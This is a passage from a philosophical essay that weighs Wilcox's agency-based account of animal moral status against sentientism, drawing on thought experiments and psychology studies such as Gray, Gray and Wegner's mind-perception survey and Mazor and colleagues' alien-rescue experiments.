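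Cochrane, who later wrote *Sentientist Politics*, also separates the two questions. He thinks people have duties to sentient animals for the animals' own sake, and that autonomy gives most humans a special interest in liberty, but he doesn't infer that autonomy is what makes humans matter. A sentientist could likewise say that agency gives a being special interests without being what makes it matter.

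Other writers combine concern for feeling with a stronger interest in liberty. Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?* starts from creatures that can feel pleasure and pain, and argues that their freedom matters for more than its results. John Hadley, in *Liberty and valuing sentient life*, starts from widespread concern about animal suffering and concludes that liberty is good in itself for animals. Valéry Giroux argues in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* that having agency is enough to have an interest in liberty. A sentientist could accept that claim without thinking that agency is what makes animals matter.

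If the Co-Extension Thesis is true, a sentientist who adopts the duty will owe it to the same beings as Wilcox does, so the two accounts need not differ in practice.

### Is liberty part of well-being?

Wilcox's 2021 paper gives even a welfarist a way to accept the duty. He adopts an objective list theory of well-being, on which some things are good for a being regardless of how they feel or whether they satisfy its desires, and he puts liberty on the list. The cat's scores of 8 and 6 then leave out part of her well-being. If liberty adds three points to her outdoor score, she has 8 indoors and 9 outdoors, and a welfarist sentientist who accepts the same theory will let her out.

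In the thesis, Wilcox had said that restricting an agent's liberty can wrong it without making its life go worse. He argued that it is good that agents have liberty, but that strictly speaking liberty is not good *for* them.

Wilcox faces a difficulty whether or not liberty is part of well-being. If it is, the contrast with welfarists disappears. If it isn't, shutting the cat in might not set back any of her interests. Wilcox would then have to explain how it wrongs *her*, since he denies moral status to anything without morally significant interests. He can say that it fails to respect her authority over her own life, but that is easier to accept about people, who can resent it when others manage their lives, than about a cat.

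### One source for status and duties

Defenders of the agency account can still claim that it is simpler. For Wilcox, the capacity that makes the cat matter also entitles the cat to make some of her own choices. A sentientist who accepts the duty of non-interference needs something besides sentience to explain it. The cat's ability to feel cold doesn't by itself suggest that she should decide for herself whether to go out in the cold.

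A critic might say that Wilcox's account also has two sources, since he explains the wrongs of pain and death by desires, and the wrong of interference by an agent's authority to choose. These can conflict, as when staying indoors would satisfy more of the cat's desires than going out. Wilcox could reply that acting for a reason involves both wanting and choosing, so they belong to a single capacity. That reply gives people who already accept the duty not to interfere some reason to prefer his account. But a hedonist who is happy to keep the cat indoors doesn't accept that duty, so she has nothing extra to explain.

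## Why sentience accounts seem right, and which view can explain it

Many people find it obvious that animals matter because they can suffer. If animals matter because they are agents, an agency theorist should be able to explain why the capacity to suffer seems so naturally to be the reason. Wilcox argues that, given the Co-Extension Thesis, people who judge by sentience are always right about which beings matter, and so they mistake sentience for the reason those beings matter.

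Suppose a woman picks mushrooms in a wood where all the edible ones smell of aniseed and none of the poisonous ones do. She chooses by smell, never falls ill, and after some years believes that the smell makes a mushroom safe. In fact a mushroom is safe because it contains no poison, but her years of eating them safely explain her mistake. Philosophers call this explaining a belief away, because the explanation doesn't require the belief to be true.

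But reliability can't fully explain why defenders of animals settled on sentience, because agency is just as reliable a guide if the two always occur together. In his thesis, Wilcox suspects that few theorists have seen the moral importance of animal agency because philosophers tend to picture an agent as someone who consciously deliberates about reasons and can revise them. Anyone who pictured agents this way but was sure that animals matter would have needed another reason why they matter, and suffering was the obvious one.

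Psychology may also help to explain why people treat sentience, not agency, as the basis of moral status. Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, describe experiments in which a coloured light signalled that either the participant or an unseen partner would get a painful electric shock. Several of the same brain regions were active in both cases. If people respond to others' pain partly as they respond to their own, pain will seem morally important before they have a theory about it, and they may have no such quick response to a frustrated aim. But a sentientist can accept all of this and add that people are right to respond to pain in this way.

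### Autonomy and being the subject of a life

In the thesis, Wilcox gives a similar explanation for the appeal of accounts based on autonomy or on being the subject of a life. Every autonomous being is an agent, and Regan's list of what makes someone the subject of a life includes the ability to start an action in pursuit of a goal.

Wilcox adds that, among known beings, exactly the same individuals are sentient, agents and subjects of a life. This is hard to reconcile with his objection that Regan's condition excludes some simple animals that feel pain. But his explanation doesn't require the three groups to match exactly, because a condition that gives the right answer about most familiar animals can still seem right to people.

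A sentientist can explain the appeal of Regan's account in much the same way, since sentience is on Regan's list too, but agency better explains the appeal of autonomy. Reflecting on one's reasons is a more developed way of acting for reasons, not a more developed way of feeling. Many people also think Truman lacks something important even though he never feels overruled, so the sentientist can't explain why people value autonomy just by saying that they hate being overruled.

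Wilcox also argues from continuity. Humans and other animals are related and have similar minds, so he finds it unlikely that humans matter for one reason and animals for a quite separate one. This is a reasonable objection to the view that humans matter because they are autonomous and animals because they feel. But it doesn't favour agency over sentience, because humans and animals share both.

### The explanation in reverse

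A sentientist who accepts the Co-Extension Thesis can give the same explanation in reverse. People who judge by agency will also always be right about which beings matter, and they may come to think that agency is the reason those beings matter. On this view, the agency theorist has mistaken a reliable sign of moral status for its basis.

The sentientist can also explain why someone would make this mistake. Law and politics mostly concern adults who can all feel, so people argue about consent, liberty and who gets to decide. Theriault and Young retell an example from Sytsma and Machery's *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* (2012). In 1550 and 1551, Sepúlveda and Las Casas debated in Valladolid whether the Spanish could rightfully enslave the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Sepúlveda called these peoples uncivilised, and Las Casas pointed to their languages, their civilisations and their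 rule of law. Neither man discussed whether they could suffer. This may show that agency contributes to moral standing, but perhaps suffering didn't come up because neither man doubted that these peoples could suffer.

Neither sentience nor agency in Wilcox's sense is directly observable. When a dog limps and refuses to climb the stairs, observers have to infer its pain from that behavior, and they also have to infer the desires and beliefs that agency requires. This weakens one reason for preferring the sentientist's version of the explanation, which is that a sign is usually easier to observe than what it indicates.

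People who reject both accounts can use the same kind of explanation. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, reports Goodpaster's view that sentience is an adaptation that helps living things avoid threats to their lives, and that life is therefore more fundamental. Goodpaster could say that sentience seems to ground moral status only because every known sentient being is alive. This would persuade few sentientists, because it explains how they could be mistaken without giving them a reason to think they are. Wilcox's explanation has the same limitation, so it helps him only if he has some other argument that sentience is not the ground.

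### Whether suffering itself matters

When a vet gives a painkiller to a dog with a broken leg, the dog is still sentient and still an agent, but its owner has less to worry about. The owner's concern changes with the pain, while the dog's moral status stays the same. If sentience is a reliable sign of moral status, that could explain why people think the dog matters, but it doesn't explain why they think the dog's *suffering* matters, which is where most sentientists start.

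Wilcox needs the attitudinal account of pleasure to fill this gap. If pain is unpleasant because the dog wants it to stop, then people who care about pain already care about a frustrated desire, and the intuition fits his explanation fairly well. His explanation fits badly if the felt-quality theory is true, and the Co-Extension Thesis doesn't improve the fit.

He could reply that the badness of pain explains how we should treat a dog but not why the dog matters. But he wants one property to explain both, so he would have to give up an important part of his view. A sentientist who separates these two questions in order to accept a duty of non-interference has a similar problem. If agency can make it wrong to interfere with a cat without being the reason the cat matters, then pain can make it wrong to kick the cat without sentience being the reason the cat matters.

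Some wrongs don't seem to involve suffering. Ladak describes Neely's example of stepping on the foot of someone with congenital analgesia, who can't feel physical pain. Neely thinks this harms the person partly because it frustrates a desire. That seems right, but the person presumably has other feelings, so the example doesn't show that someone without any feelings could be harmed.

Theriault and Young discuss a case from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that supports the opposite conclusion. A cow that wants to be eaten recommends parts of its body to the diners, and Arthur Dent, disgusted, asks for a green salad. Theriault and Young think Arthur still cares about the cow's capacity to feel, despite what it wants. But he may instead be disgusted that somebody bred the cow to want this, and an agency theorist who objects to tampering with animals' desires could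 share that disgust.

### Judgements about impossible beings

One way to decide between the accounts is to imagine a being with only sentience or only agency. Most people would probably say that a creature in constant pain matters even if it could do nothing about the pain, not even turn its attention elsewhere, and this judgement favours sentience accounts.

Ladak describes Chalmers's zombie trolley problem, which involves beings that act without feeling. A runaway train will kill one conscious human unless someone diverts it towards five zombies. Chalmers thinks it is clearly right to divert the train, and his informal polls support him. He is less sure what to do when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. The case doesn't count much against Wilcox, though, because his thesis requires agents to be conscious, so the zombies would not be agents. It also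 tests whether consciousness matters, not whether pleasure and pain do. Vulcans, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain, would be a better test, but philosophers disagree about them.

Kagan imagines a creature that experiences only blue. He thinks it has no moral standing, but that we would be much more likely to grant it some if it also had a preference for experiencing blue. On the attitudinal account of pleasure, a creature that wants the experience it is having enjoys that experience. Adding the desire therefore also adds a pleasure, so we can't tell whether the desire changed our minds, as it seems to, or the pleasure did.

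Since the Co-Extension Thesis rules out both the helpless creature and Vulcans, Wilcox could say that people who think they are imagining such beings are imagining something else. They may picture the helpless creature straining to get away, or a Vulcan taking slight satisfaction in its work. Their judgements would then be about beings that have both sentience and agency, and would support neither account.

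On the other hand, if people can imagine the helpless creature clearly and in detail, that is some evidence that it is possible, and so some evidence against the thesis. The evidence is weak, since plenty of people think they can imagine a flat map, with every country in one piece, that needs five colours to keep neighbouring countries distinct, and mathematicians have proved that there is no such map. But Wilcox supports his own view by saying how difficult it is to imagine final desires without agency, so he can't entirely dismiss evidence from what people can imagine.

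A judgement about an impossible case can also reveal what someone believes. A woman who is certain that God could never permit cruelty can still say whether cruelty would be wrong if he did, and her answer shows whether she thinks it is wrong because he forbids it. Similarly, someone who would still worry about the helpless creature thinks that feeling is enough for moral status. She may be mistaken, just as the mushroom picker would be mistaken to eat a poisonous mushroom because it smelled of aniseed.

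So if the thesis is true, these judgements are mostly evidence about the people who make them. If it is false because some possible creature suffers but can't act, the judgement that this creature matters is ordinary evidence, and it is a serious problem for Wilcox's account.

### Which features lead people to care

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, the psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) surveyed ordinary people online about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, several adults, a robot and God. In each survey, respondents compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or on one of six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

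Two groups of capacities accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The first, which the researchers called Experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88 per cent. The second, which they called Agency, included self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for 8 per cent. Respondents' reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its Experience score (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with its Agency score (0.26). Their willingness to punish a character for causing a death correlated strongly with its Agency score (0.82) and only weakly with its Experience score (0.22).

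This may be weaker support for sentientism than it seems, because the question about harm asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm. Their answers may reflect sympathy or squeamishness as much as any view about obligations. When the survey asked which character they would save from destruction, the answers correlated with both scores. All these correlations are also based on only 13 characters, so a few unusual ones, such as God and the robot, could have a large effect.

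"Agency" in this study also means much more than Wilcox requires. A dog can take a sandwich for a reason without exercising self-control or telling right from wrong. Desire, which is central to Wilcox's notion of agency, fits the Experience group slightly better than the Agency group. In Gray and colleagues' supplementary data on how closely each capacity went with each group, desire scored 0.76 for Experience and 0.64 for Agency. People who were reluctant to harm characters with high Experience scores may therefore have been responding partly to what those characters wanted. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it is premature to conclude from such results that people think of mental life as having just these two parts.

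Sytsma and Machery offer a different explanation of sentientism's appeal. They argue that people use two independent cues when they judge moral standing, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain and the complexity of a being's thought and way of life. In their view, philosophers have divided into two traditions because each tradition reflects one of these cues. Theriault and Young summarise the experiments, which asked whether lethal research on various beings would be acceptable:

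| Subjects of the research | Effect of Experience | Effect of Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | More opposition | None |
| A newly discovered alien race | None | More opposition |
| A single alien | Slightly more opposition | More opposition |

If this is right, people respond to both features directly, so neither side needs to say that the other has mistaken a sign of what grounds moral status for the ground itself. This is a difficulty for Wilcox's claim that one capacity explains the appeal of all these accounts, but two cues can indicate a single thing, as colour and softness both indicate that a peach is ripe. The alien race in the experiments also has a complex way of life, which involves far more than the simple agency Wilcox has in mind, so the experiments don't show that people give any weight to simple agency.

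More recent experiments by Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, involved 652 adults. In the first experiment, 50 participants read about pairs of imaginary alien species that differed in some ability or bodily feature. A fire had trapped a group of each species, and participants chose which group to save. The group with the extra feature always had ten members. The other group began with ten, but each time a participant saved the group with the feature, the other group gained a member for the next participant. Otherwise, it lost one. The researchers ran five chains of ten participants each and averaged the final sizes of this second group. An average above ten means people tended to favour the aliens with the feature.

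| What was special about the ten aliens | Average final size of the other group |
|---|---|
| They could tell very similar objects apart and link a light with a later treat | 14.4 |
| They kept tools for later and waited for fruit to ripen | 13.6 |
| They had red blood and DNA with the same four bases as human DNA | 13.6 |
| They put up with cold for sweeter berries and avoided angry faces when in a bad mood | 12.0 |
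| They noticed dirt on their faces in a mirror and hid when caught stealing | 11.6 |

Mazor and colleagues acknowledge that the chains were too short for these numbers to be exact exchange rates. They conclude from all three experiments that beliefs about consciousness contribute to judgements of moral status. That gives some support to the idea that people care about experience, but it doesn't separate sentience from agency. In the pair that comes closest to testing sentience, both species had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. And an alien that accepts cold in return for sweeter berries, or saves a tool for later, is acting for a reason.

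Such research can test claims about why people find an account attractive, but it can't show which feature grounds moral status. Everyone might judge by a feature that only accompanies the one that matters. People also respond to things that neither side thinks fundamental, such as the aliens' blood and DNA. In the studies reported in *Humans first*, participants treated mental capacity as more important for animals than for humans, and many thought that members of any species should put their own species first. Wilcox and most sentientists would say that those participants were wrong about what matters, so neither side can treat popular opinion as decisive when it agrees with them.

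An experiment that asked participants about people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but don't mind it, might be more directly relevant to Wilcox's explanation. If participants stopped worrying about the pain when they learned that the person didn't mind it, their concern would seem to be about pain that someone wants to be rid of, as his explanation requires. But a sentientist would expect the same result, because she can say that a pain nobody minds is not unpleasant.
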